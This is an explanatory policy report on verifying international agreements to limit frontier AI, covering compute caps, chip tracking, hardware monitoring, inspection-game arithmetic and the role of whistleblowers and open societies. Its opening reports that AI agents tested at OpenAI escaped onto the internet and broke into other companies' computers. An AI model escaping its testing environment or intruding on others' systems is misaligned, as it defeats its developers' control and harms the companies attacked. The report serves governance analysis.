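# Whether Democratic Openness and Verifiable Agreements Could Limit Dangerous AI Development

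## What an AI agreement would limit, and what is in dispute

Some researchers and company executives want states to limit the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence by international agreement. They fear that AI systems will help people make biological weapons or attack computer networks, or that developers will lose control of them. Their proposals borrow from arms control, in which rival states accept common restrictions on weapons. Calls to slow down go back at least to 2023, and they multiplied in 2026, after AI agents being tested at OpenAI escaped onto the internet and broke into other companies' computers. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The United States and China have reached two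 agreements, neither of which limits what anyone may build. They agreed to hold a dialogue, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but this understanding appears in no written statement.

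People disagree about whether a real limit could hold between democracies and authoritarian states. One side argues that states can limit only what they can verify, and that verification depends on openness at home: an independent press, protected whistleblowers, legislatures and courts. The other side replies that authoritarian rivals would cheat or race ahead, so limits would bind only the democracies.

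### Models, compute and chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train it by using software to adjust billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model performs well on its training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Running the finished model for users, called inference, also takes computing power. Training and inference both run on AI chips, which are specialised, expensive processors. These chips come from a narrow supply chain, and developers install them by the thousand in data centres.

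Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to an estimate cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format usual for training. At half that speed, a thousand H100s would complete 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three weeks, and sixteen would take about four years.

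### The kinds of limit

The most direct limit is a cap on training compute. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft treaty would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. They set the cap low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and it would forbid new runs on the scale of DeepSeek-R1. The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. By the arithmetic above, a hidden cluster of that size could pass 10²² FLOP in about two weeks but would need years to reach the cap.

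However, training compute is only a proxy for danger. Better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same number of operations, so a cap that is safe one year may be too loose a few years later. Scher and colleagues therefore add a ban on research that advances AI toward superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. This ban needs a different kind of evidence, because a new algorithm may exist only in a few people's heads and notebooks, without the power and building that a large training run needs. The draft therefore relies on interviews and whistleblowers, among other means, so researchers' freedom to speak matters more for this ban than for the compute cap.

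A duty to declare large training runs would be less restrictive. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) examines a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would announce every run above a set size in advance and submit it to monitoring. Large runs would remain legal unless concealed, and each side would gain warning of the other's runs. Daley thinks this agreement is plausible if both governments expect development to continue and neither expects a short lead to become a lasting monopoly. He concedes that a government that does expect such a monopoly would have little reason to give its rival notice.

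Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed it in a plan whose last step is coordination with authoritarian governments. As Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Pacing is the least defined of these limits, and inspectors would not know what to measure until someone chose a standard. Leicht and Singer (2026) point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the industry has yet to decide whether to set thresholds for what models can do, ration computing power, or regulate how companies divide their resources between serving customers and building new systems.

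### Verification

Verification is how parties to an agreement judge whether the others comply. They can use satellites, devices attached to chips, visits to data centres and interviews with staff. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, since a state that holds back alone could end up at a strategic disadvantage while barely reducing the common danger. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that the cheater would be a well-resourced government, which would be much harder to catch than a company cutting corners.

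Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a state's declared uses of computing power are accurate, and establish that there are no undeclared ones. The first task at least starts from a known building and a set of records, but the second requires evidence that no undeclared use exists anywhere in a large country. Citizens and employees who are free to talk would seem to help most with the second. Success at both tasks would still not show that the rule itself was any good, because a state can prove that it stayed below a compute threshold and still have built something dangerous.

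No verification system removes all doubt. Instruments have limits, but as Daley stresses, governments decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, and opponents of an agreement can always ask for more certainty.

### The two arguments

The case for openness is older than AI. The physicist Niels Bohr wrote to the United Nations in 1950 that the nuclear age called for an open world, in which information passed freely between countries. Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet physicist and dissident, argued in his 1975 Nobel lecture that disarmament and international security require open societies. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the American atomic bomb project, later promoted societal verification, in which citizens, employees, journalists and scientists, rather than official inspectors, detect violations.

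The argument, applied to AI, is roughly that a government that wants to train a forbidden model must hide chips, forge records, and keep its engineers, suppliers and power companies quiet. That is difficult where newspapers can publish a leak, courts can protect the person who leaked, and a legislature can demand the documents. In a closed state, which has no independent press, independent courts or legal opposition, inspectors depend much more on what the government lets them see, so a clean inspection is weaker evidence. The domestic institutions of an open state can also punish a leader who breaks a public commitment, which political scientists call an audience cost. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), which works with parliaments, makes the more modest claim that members of parliament will have a key role in monitoring compliance with international AI agreements once they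 exist.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue strongly against such an agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that American companies would largely comply because US courts enforce treaties as law, while the Chinese Communist Party, which stands above the law, would ensure that Chinese companies did not. Because China is behind in models and chips, they say, an agreement that slowed everyone on paper would help it catch up. They think inspection could not solve this problem because AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and nothing an inspector could count would differ between the two uses. They conclude that Washington should deny China chips and manufacturing tools while developing AI as fast as it can.

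Parts of this argument are weaker than its tone suggests. According to the article, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing the passage on inspection, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it. The passage's objection also doesn't apply to compute caps, which limit the training run and not what people later do with the model. Dodge and Hochberg's claim that Beijing strongly wants arms control for AI fits poorly with Leicht and Singer's report that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as fearmongering that September. A more serious objection, which doesn't depend on any of these points, is that one country's courts enforce a treaty while the other's ruling party can ignore it.

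Milder forms of the competition argument are common among people who do want limits. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments, and Axios describes a fear among American laboratories and policymakers that slowing down alone would give China the lead. This is an objection to restraint by one side, and it leaves room for an agreement that both sides keep, provided each can tell whether the other is complying.

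Both camps think that closed states are hard to check, but they differ over what to do about it. In this dispute, "verification depends on openness" can mean at least three things.

Openness can be read as a requirement, meaning that an agreement is worthless unless every party is an open society. On this reading, democracies should make agreements only with each other. The Decoder described an essay that Amodei published in June 2026 as a plan for an alliance of like-minded democracies walled off from autocracies, though his later pacing proposal does include an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The Toda Peace Institute objects that a system that leaves out large parts of the world will struggle to achieve verification at all. A single durable, well-verified agreement with a closed state on a comparable technology would show that openness is not a requirement.

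A weaker claim is that openness helps. Free journalists and protected employees make violations easier to find, but an agreement can survive without them if other sources of evidence are good enough. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal those people are.

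The remaining possibility is that chips, sensors and inspectors could be enough to verify compliance, whatever the inspected country's political system. Baker and colleagues come closest to this view. They argue that any one of six kinds of monitoring, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, and three of the six rely on hardware alone. But they add that states could probably circumvent the hardware methods until much more research is done.

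### When cheating does not pay

Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector and a party with a reason to break the rules. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace them to studies of arms control in the 1960s. A simple one shows what the two camps disagree about. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real country.

Count obedience as zero. A state that cheats gains G if nobody notices and loses L if the other parties catch it in time, which they do with probability p. On average, cheating is then worth

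(1 − p)G − pL.

This is negative, so that cheating does not pay, when

p > G/(G + L).

In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) derives the same condition as an upper limit on the chance that a violation goes undetected.

Suppose that G = 1 and L = 4. The formula gives 1/5, so any chance of detection above 0.2 is enough to deter cheating. If the secret project promises a decisive advantage and the punishment is mild, so that G = 9 and L = 1, the required probability rises to 0.9. An inspection system that catches half of all violations would deter the first state, which would lose 1.5 on average by cheating, but not the second, which would gain 4. The required probability depends only on the ratio of G to L, so a government that cannot improve detection in the second case can raise the penalty instead. With L = 36, a detection probability just above 0.2 would again be enough.

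A violation must be detected in time. Daley notes that a system which finds a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning, and the formula counts such a late discovery as no discovery. *Timely inspection and deterrence* calls the longest permissible delay the critical time. For AI, that time may shrink even while everyone complies. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips, so a secret project started later reaches the frozen frontier sooner. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, but 5.74 months if it started two years later. In month 18.9, the agreement stops being worth the monitoring it needs. These figures depend on assumed inputs, and the direction of the change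 is more reliable.

False alarms raise the probability of detection needed to deter cheating, because a state that complies may still be accused. Avenhaus shows that an inspector who dislikes false alarms and is free to skip inspections will sometimes skip them, which tempts the other side to cheat some of the time. In his model, the problem disappears if the inspector credibly commits in advance to a fixed inspection policy.

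Openness is supposed to raise p, because more people can see a violation and report it, and to raise L, because courts, legislatures and voters can punish the leader responsible. Rivalry raises G, because a secret project is worth more when a lead in AI looks more decisive. L also depends on whether other governments punish violations. Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other powers knew about and did not punish. There, p was high and L was close to zero, so more openness in Germany would not obviously have helped.

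The condition has to hold for each party separately, which raises the asymmetry that worries Dodge and Hochberg. A democracy may face a high p and a high L even without inspectors, because of its own press and courts, while its rival faces neither. Technical inspection could close part of that gap by raising p for the closed state. But inspection cannot raise L, so for the condition to hold, a closed state with little to fear at home would have to expect a costly response from abroad.

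## What outsiders can check about AI training

If two rival states adopted the declaration agreement that Daley examines, with the threshold set at 10²⁶ FLOP, monitors would have to judge only whether each state had declared its large runs, not whether a model is dangerous. Judging danger is very difficult because AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language account of Scher and Thiergart's work.

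The monitors would still have to find out how many suitable chips each state has, where the chips are, and what they compute. Otherwise a state could understate the size of a run, leave a run at a known data centre undeclared, or train in a data centre the other side does not know about.

### A run of 10²⁶ FLOP

An AI chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second manages perhaps 40% of that in a real training run, because it spends time waiting for data and for other chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes

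10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer with 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts (MW) of power with about 10,000 H100 chips, or one kilowatt per chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would draw about 100 MW and use 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. By comparison, training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

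Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. The operator needs heavy power lines to bring the energy in and a great deal of cooling equipment to get rid of it, and the cooling equipment is what most clearly distinguishes a data centre from other large buildings in satellite pictures. A state could use fewer chips, but it would then have to wait longer for its model:

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Approximate power |
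|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 100 MW |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 10 MW |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 1 MW |

The smallest of these projects hardly matters, because its model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished. The largest is easy to spot, but monitors who noticed it only when it began to draw full power would have less than a month to work out what it was doing before it finished. Building a site of that size takes much longer, so they would do better to look for the construction.

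### Methods that need no consent

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the cooperation they require. Five are national technical means, which a state can use to watch another state without its consent: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Three depend on access to data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The other two depend on features that manufacturers would build into the chips.

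Satellite images mainly help monitors find where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten consider them reliable for sites above 10 MW and doubtful below that, so they should reveal a 100 MW cluster but might miss a smaller one that needs most of a year for the same training run. Monitors could also estimate a site's energy use and convert it into an approximate number of operations, which gives a rough upper limit on what the site could have computed. They couldn't tell from this whether the chips trained a model, served customers or simulated the climate, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm.

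Customs and payment records help outsiders count chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI, using public sources, traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to the companies that owned them. It identified the buildings for only about 3 million, or 15% of the total. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without tracing them to a company, and the reference run needs less than a tenth of those 1.1 million. Epoch AI was looking only for large, visible facilities, and an intelligence agency should be able to do better. Still, these figures suggest that monitors would find it much easier to learn who bought the chips than where the buyers put them.

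Some of these methods have already worked on China. Wasil and colleagues point out that economists have compared its electricity consumption with its reported growth and concluded that the growth figures may be exaggerated. The Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, used commercial satellite images to reveal tunnelling at China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Tunnels and power stations are large physical objects, but Harack, Trager and colleagues think unilateral methods are of limited use for rules about computation, since one state cannot reliably see in detail what another state's computers are doing. They make this argument in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 study.

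### What inspectors can learn inside

Inspectors with access to a data centre could count the chips, compare their serial numbers with a declared inventory, look for tampering and read the activity logs. At a chip factory, they could estimate the maximum number of chips it could make from its floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. At an AI company, they could examine code and training records and question staff.

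Scher and Thiergart advise monitors to track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. This is practical because few companies control the key steps in the supply chain. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If monitors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, they would only have to search for the millions of chips that existed before the agreement and that Epoch AI could not locate.

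Once inspectors know about a data centre, they can account for its chip time much as an auditor accounts for money. Over 90 days, a site with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days available, and a run at the declaration threshold needs about a third of them (2.9 million). If the operator can account for 95% of the chip time, the remaining 5% is enough for only about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is well below the threshold. Fairly crude accounts would therefore be enough to rule out an undeclared run of that size at this one site.

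National accounts of chip time with a 5% gap would not rule out an unrecorded training run at the threshold. Three million chips provide about 1.1 billion chip-days a year, and a run at the threshold takes 0.26% of that. The missing 5% would be enough for almost nineteen runs, if somebody could combine it. Baker and colleagues similarly think external sensors are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a fairly large margin of error.

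Developers' accounts of their training runs might also be false. To test them, a monitor could repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared run and check whether the results approximately match. If a tenth of the record were false, and every false part failed the test, twenty random checks would have an 88% chance of finding at least one false part. Monitors could therefore test a large run by repeating only a small part of it. Baker and colleagues warn that some false records might pass, so monitors would need further tests. Repeating the work also requires a computer that both governments trust with the developer's code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

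### Checks built into the hardware

Inspectors could visit less often if chips could prove where they were. Several servers could send a chip signals, and the delay before each reply would show the greatest distance the chip could be from that server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replied within 10 milliseconds could be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, but MIRI notes that current chips do not protect such a key well enough against a well-resourced attacker.

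Chips could also report what they compute. Wasil and colleagues cite graphics chips on which Nvidia's software could detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Ansari describes a design that would put about 10,000 small security circuits on each AI chip to count down a permitted amount of computation. Together, the circuits would take up less than 1% of the space on an H100, but nobody has published a working prototype, and the chips already in use lack these circuits.

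Some monitoring equipment could sit outside the chips, such as a power sensor that records how much electricity a chip draws, or a network tap that copies a sample of the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording hashes, which are short codes calculated from data, for all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that the declared work produced traffic with the same hashes. The method does not cover chips outside the declared data centre.

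Power readings can distinguish training from other work under favourable conditions. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using power consumption and other measurements from cooperative operators. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on operators who were trying to disguise their work. Even at 95% accuracy, false alarms would outnumber real detections if undeclared training runs were rare. If a classifier was wrong 5% of the time in both directions, and monitors used it on 1,000 computing jobs that included one undeclared training run, they would probably catch the run but also flag about 50 other jobs. Monitors could use the results to decide where to look next, but a flag alone would be weak grounds for accusing a government.

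Researchers have begun to test the harder case of undeclared training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses electrical measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip, including some taken during training that was declared as ordinary service to users. This is the right kind of test, but a national monitoring system would have to work on many thousands of chips of different types.

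Scher and Thiergart favour a blunter method that does not require monitors to see any code. During training, chips must repeatedly exchange updates to the model. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, a full exchange comes to about two terabytes. Monitors could therefore let chips communicate quickly within groups of, say, 128 but only slowly with anything outside the group. Each group could still answer users, since a page of text takes only a few kilobytes, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough, as long as monitors had physical access.

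### How the layers combine

Baker and colleagues consider six kinds of monitoring, which they call layers: security features on the chip, network taps, power and other physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite pictures and financial audits only as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. They hope that if one layer misses a violation, another will catch it.

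Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the probability that each layer detects a particular violation in time. If the layers fail independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

p = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ).

Each bracket is the chance that one layer misses a violation, and multiplying them gives the chance that all of them miss it. Three layers with detection probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 would together have a 0.79 chance of detecting a violation. Six layers that each caught only one violation in three would have a 0.91 chance. In the earlier example of a state that expected a decisive advantage and a mild punishment, deterrence required a 0.9 chance of detection, which these six layers would just meet.

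That result depends heavily on independence. Suppose there is a chance c that the violation takes place somewhere none of the layers reaches, such as a site whose chips never entered any record. The formula becomes

p = (1 − c)[1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)].

With c = 0.2, the six layers reach only 0.73, and no number of additional layers could raise the total above 0.8.

Baker and colleagues describe their layers as largely independent, but in a closed state several could fail for the same reason. If the government frightened its employees into silence, whistleblower programmes and interviews would both fail, and the other four layers would have a combined 0.80 chance of detecting a violation. The three hardware layers are not ready either, so for now only national intelligence would remain, with a one in three chance, plus whatever satellites and inspectors add. These numbers are only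 illustrative, but they show why an agreement might look robust and still depend on one or two sources of evidence.

Layers can also help one another, which the formula leaves out. Baker and colleagues point out that tampering with monitoring hardware requires people, any of whom might reveal it. A state that tried to defeat one layer could therefore be detected through another.

More layers of verification or better sensors at known sites would not help monitors find unknown ones. Suppose monitors had a 95% chance of detecting a false declaration and a 90% chance of detecting an undeclared run at a known data centre, but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden data centre. A rational cheater would build the hidden data centre, so the whole system would have about a 40% chance of detecting cheating.

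### Which methods work in a closed state

Some methods lose most of their value where people cannot speak freely, while others only need the government to let inspectors or equipment in.

| Method | What it can establish | Use in a closed state | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared pictures | Location of large sites | Need no consent | Available |
| Customs, payment and power data | Rough numbers of chips and operations | Better for imports than for records the government controls | Available |
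| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Needs no consent, but faces counter-intelligence | Available |
| Inspections of factories and data centres | Number, location and use of known chips | Need the government's consent | Available |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Potentially any violation | Weak if the state can punish those who talk | Available |
| Network taps and power sensors | Use of known chips | Need consent to install, then depend little on local freedoms | Mostly needs research |
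| Features built into chips | Location and use of chips | Harder to trust if the state makes its own chips | Mostly needs research |

A closed government can refuse access more easily than an open one, because no court or newspaper will press it to cooperate. But the other parties would see the refusal, and Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation in itself, just as nuclear inspectors can presume that a state that obstructs them is hiding something. This would work without a free press in the inspected country, but only if the other parties were willing to act on the refusal.

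Chip tracking also doesn't depend much on domestic freedom, as long as most chips come from a few foreign factories. Domestic freedom would matter more if a closed state built a large chip industry of its own. Ansari warns that the period in which manufacturing is concentrated enough for hardware controls is getting shorter, and that developing the controls may take about as long as that period lasts.

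### What a count of operations misses

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, while AI has no comparable method for detecting harm before it happens. The declared-run agreement survives this objection because it concerns chips, buildings and electricity, but the objection does apply to measuring the danger that the count is supposed to indicate.

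Better algorithms also make monitoring harder. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability halves every year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take an eighth of that, which 12,500 chips could supply in 29 days on about 12.5 MW. The project would then be below the declaration threshold and close to the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. If the parties lowered the threshold to keep up, monitors would have to find smaller sites among many more ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as thresholds fall, the search for hidden chips fails first, well before the monitoring of known sites.

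Developers also improve models after the main training run by training them further on particular tasks and letting them compute for longer before answering. A rule that counted only the main run would miss these improvements. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on the main run, but they accept that states may later need to monitor the other stages.

If developers can train a model across several small data centres, monitors cannot ignore small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that such training will become possible with little loss of efficiency, so they would extend monitoring to small data centres. Tracking individual chips should work better in that case than searching for large buildings, because training would still need roughly the same total number of chips.

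None of the technical proposals would permanently hold back a capability. Baker and colleagues think the newest models can be overseen through verification while governments prepare defences, before cheaper chips and better methods put the same capability within reach of many more people.

### Whether monitoring could start now

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2026, argues that the United States and China could monitor a slowdown without new technology. Each country would send inspectors to work beside the staff of the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would be allowed to read internal messages, code, experiment logs and records of chip use, most of which the companies already collect for their own purposes, and could use AI systems to search this material for violations. According to the commentary,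 the inspectors could enforce even detailed rules, such as limits on what a company does to a model after its main training run or on AI systems that conduct AI research by themselves.

According to the commentary, sceptics reply that governments would refuse inspections that exposed trade secrets and other sensitive information. Monitors would then need technology that proved compliance without revealing such information, and sceptics say current versions could not withstand a hostile government. Several technical studies support their point about current technology. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort, which would include putting special monitoring hardware in data centres and building a data centre that both sides had checked. Ansari cites estimates that on-chip computation counters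 would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely, or 5.5 to 8 years in total.

Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Fitting external devices to existing chips would avoid much of that expense, though it might take millions of devices. Scher and Thiergart think developers could design and test one such device, a secure processor that monitors an AI chip, in less than two years. By comparison, the research grants that Baker and colleagues list for this kind of hardware total only $4.1 million in 2024 and an expected $2–10 million announced in 2025.

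These estimates conflict less than they seem to because they assume different amounts of access. Harack and colleagues deliberately made the task hard by assuming that algorithms would improve quickly, that militaries and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that an agreement might have to cover that work without exposing it. AI Frontiers assumes that governments would accept a good deal of exposure, partly on the grounds that rivals can steal the companies' secrets anyway. Scher and Thiergart take a middle position. They say most of their methods need years of research, but physical inspections could begin at once and often substitute for the missing technology.

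AI Frontiers makes a good case for inspecting known companies, where inspectors with that much access would have a fair chance of noticing a month-long run on 100,000 chips. Its plan for finding unknown sites is less convincing. Under this plan, chip makers would hand over their production and sales records, and monitors would compare them with the declared chips and with satellite and electricity data. That should work for new chips, but monitors would start with incomplete records of where older chips went. The commentary also cites no trial of such inspections at an AI company, and relies mainly on the precedent of Russian and American inspectors counting each other's warheads.

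How soon monitoring could start depends heavily on the threshold. Monitoring for a declaration rule at 10²⁶ FLOP could begin with inspectors, sales records and satellites, and improve as the hardware matured. The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would be much harder to police, because the thousand or so chips that could reach it within a month would draw only about 1 MW.

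## What a free press, whistleblowers and legislatures reveal

A thousand chips drawing 1 MW would be hard to find from above, but the people who bought, installed and ran them would know where they were. The case for openness depends largely on the chance that one of those people would tell someone.

### The argument from Bohr to Rotblat

In a 1944 memorandum to President Roosevelt, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, Niels Bohr argued that states could prevent a secret arms race only by being open about industry and military preparations, and that they would hardly agree to this without a guarantee of common security in return. Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) reprinted this memorandum with two later ones. The March 1945 memorandum proposed opening every major technical enterprise, civilian or military, to international control. By 1948, with the UN's negotiations on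 atomic weapons making no progress, Bohr wanted the United States to offer full mutual openness as a first step. He argued that a government that refused would seem to lack confidence in its own cause.

Bohr mainly asked states to open themselves to one another. He did not require elections or opposition parties, and he thought openness would serve every nation whatever its social and economic system. A closed state could therefore do much of what he asked by admitting inspectors to its factories and laboratories, though he also wanted free discussion across borders, which censorship would prevent. The Soviet Union eventually did some of this. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel credits Evgeny Velikhov, Mikhail Gorbachev's adviser on nuclear arms control, with initiatives that opened Soviet nuclear weapons and missile-defence programmes to international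 scrutiny between 1986 and 1989. The country was still a one-party state then, although its politics were becoming freer.

In *Peace, Progress, Human Rights*, Andrei Sakharov (1975) called disarmament "inconceivable without an open society with freedom of information", and he added the rights to publish, to travel and to emigrate. He argued that disarmament needed international inspection groups, which presupposed greater social openness. In the same lecture he called balanced disarmament necessary and possible, and sketched an agreement that would begin with each state declaring its forces. He wanted civic rights to advance alongside disarmament from the start, and did not tell the democracies to wait until the Soviet Union was free. His position was therefore less strict than the view that an agreement with a closed state is worthless. The Soviet government did not let him travel to Oslo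 to receive his prize, and according to the Nobel Prize website's profile, *Andrei Sakharov*, it stripped him of his titles and exiled him to the city of Gorky in 1980.

In *Societal Verification*, Joseph Rotblat (1993) proposed a treaty that would require every party to pass a law making it a citizen's right and duty to report violations to an international authority. He thought instruments and inspectors could already verify cuts that left only a few per cent of existing nuclear arsenals, but not a complete ban, because a state that hid even a few bombs could blackmail everyone else. Verification that was 90–95% effective was generally acceptable for other weapons, he thought, but for nuclear weapons it had to be very nearly 100% effective, and he expected citizens to make up the shortfall.

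Earlier writers whom Rotblat cites had proposed stronger incentives to report violations. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn wanted rewards for informants and asylum for them and their families. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested a tax-free award of a million dollars. The accused government would pay it, and would get the money back if the information proved false. Lewis Bohn, an arms-control researcher, wanted to make it a crime to keep a violation secret from the inspectors.

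Rotblat expected the most from scientists. Their organisations could keep a register of people with the relevant skills and notice when someone changed jobs or stopped publishing, or when an institute hired more young engineers than its stated work required. Outsiders could watch for the same signs in AI. If thirty well-known researchers stopped publishing in the same month and would not name their employer, that would be informative even if none of them disclosed anything confidential.

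Rotblat's evidence that people would report their own governments is thin. It comes from a 1958 poll in six countries. In each country, at least half of respondents said they would report secret bomb-making. Scientists and engineers were more willing than others (84% versus 69%). But people risk nothing by giving a pollster this answer, and all six countries were democracies. Rotblat acknowledged the general view that citizens' reporting would be ineffective outside democracies, but he thought a treaty could change this. A country like Saddam Hussein's Iraq would have to either accept monitoring offices on its soil, where citizens could report violations, or stay out of the treaty and face sanctions as a presumed bomb-maker.

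Nobody has tried Rotblat's scheme. Negotiators of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons considered a "Rotblat clause" to protect citizens who reported violations, but did not agree on it, according to the workshop report *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023).

### From an insider to an inquiry

For a violation to come out in this way, someone involved must understand what the project is, have a reason to speak, and have some protection from the consequences. A journalist, an official or an inspector must then take the information seriously and pass it on. Finally, an authority with the power to demand documents or enter buildings must investigate.

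Many people would work on a forbidden training run without understanding it. A technician who replaces a failed server cannot tell from the server how long the run will last or whether anyone has declared it. The researchers who planned the run would know, and so would some managers and officials. Suppose that n people understand the project and that each of them, independently, has a probability s of reporting it in time. As with independent layers of monitoring, the chance of at least one report is

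1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

With 200 such people and a 1% chance that each will report, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If fear or loyalty cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the total drops to 18%. A report must also lead to action. If each report had only an even chance of producing a timely inquiry, each person's 1% chance would in effect become 0.5%, and the total would fall from 87% to about 63%. Even these figures overstate the chance, because they assume that people decide independently, while a government would choose all 200 for their loyalty and watch them in the same way.

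A closed state probably cannot run a large project with far fewer people knowing about it than an open state could, but it can make each of them much less likely to speak by punishing those who do and their relatives. No domestic newspaper would print an employee's story, so the employee would have to evade state surveillance to reach a foreign one. No domestic court or legislature would follow the story up. Foreign journalists can replace domestic ones, and a treaty can give foreign inspectors the right to enter, but nobody abroad can protect an employee who stays in the country. Clark and Sohn's offer of asylum would help only those who could get out with their families.

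Rotblat also worried that a flood of false reports could discredit the system, and that a government planning to cheat might send them on purpose. He suggested ignoring anonymous reports and checking the good faith of everyone else who came forward. But that would exclude many of the frightened employees whose evidence is most useful. An inspectorate could instead use anonymous tips to decide where to look, and accuse nobody until it had found evidence.

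### Dimona and Natanz

Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant, gave the Sunday Times of London an account and photographs of the country's secret weapons programme. The newspaper said his information pointed to an Israeli arsenal of up to 200 warheads, which would have ranked sixth in the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Peace Group Voices ‘Profound Shock’ at Vanunu Spy Conviction*. By the time the newspaper had checked his claims and published them on 5 October 1986, he had disappeared. An Israeli agent had lured him to Rome on 30 September, where others drugged and kidnapped him, according to Amnesty International UK. JTA's *Vanunu sentenced to 18 years for treason espionage* reports that a Jerusalem court sentenced him to 18 years for treason and espionage.

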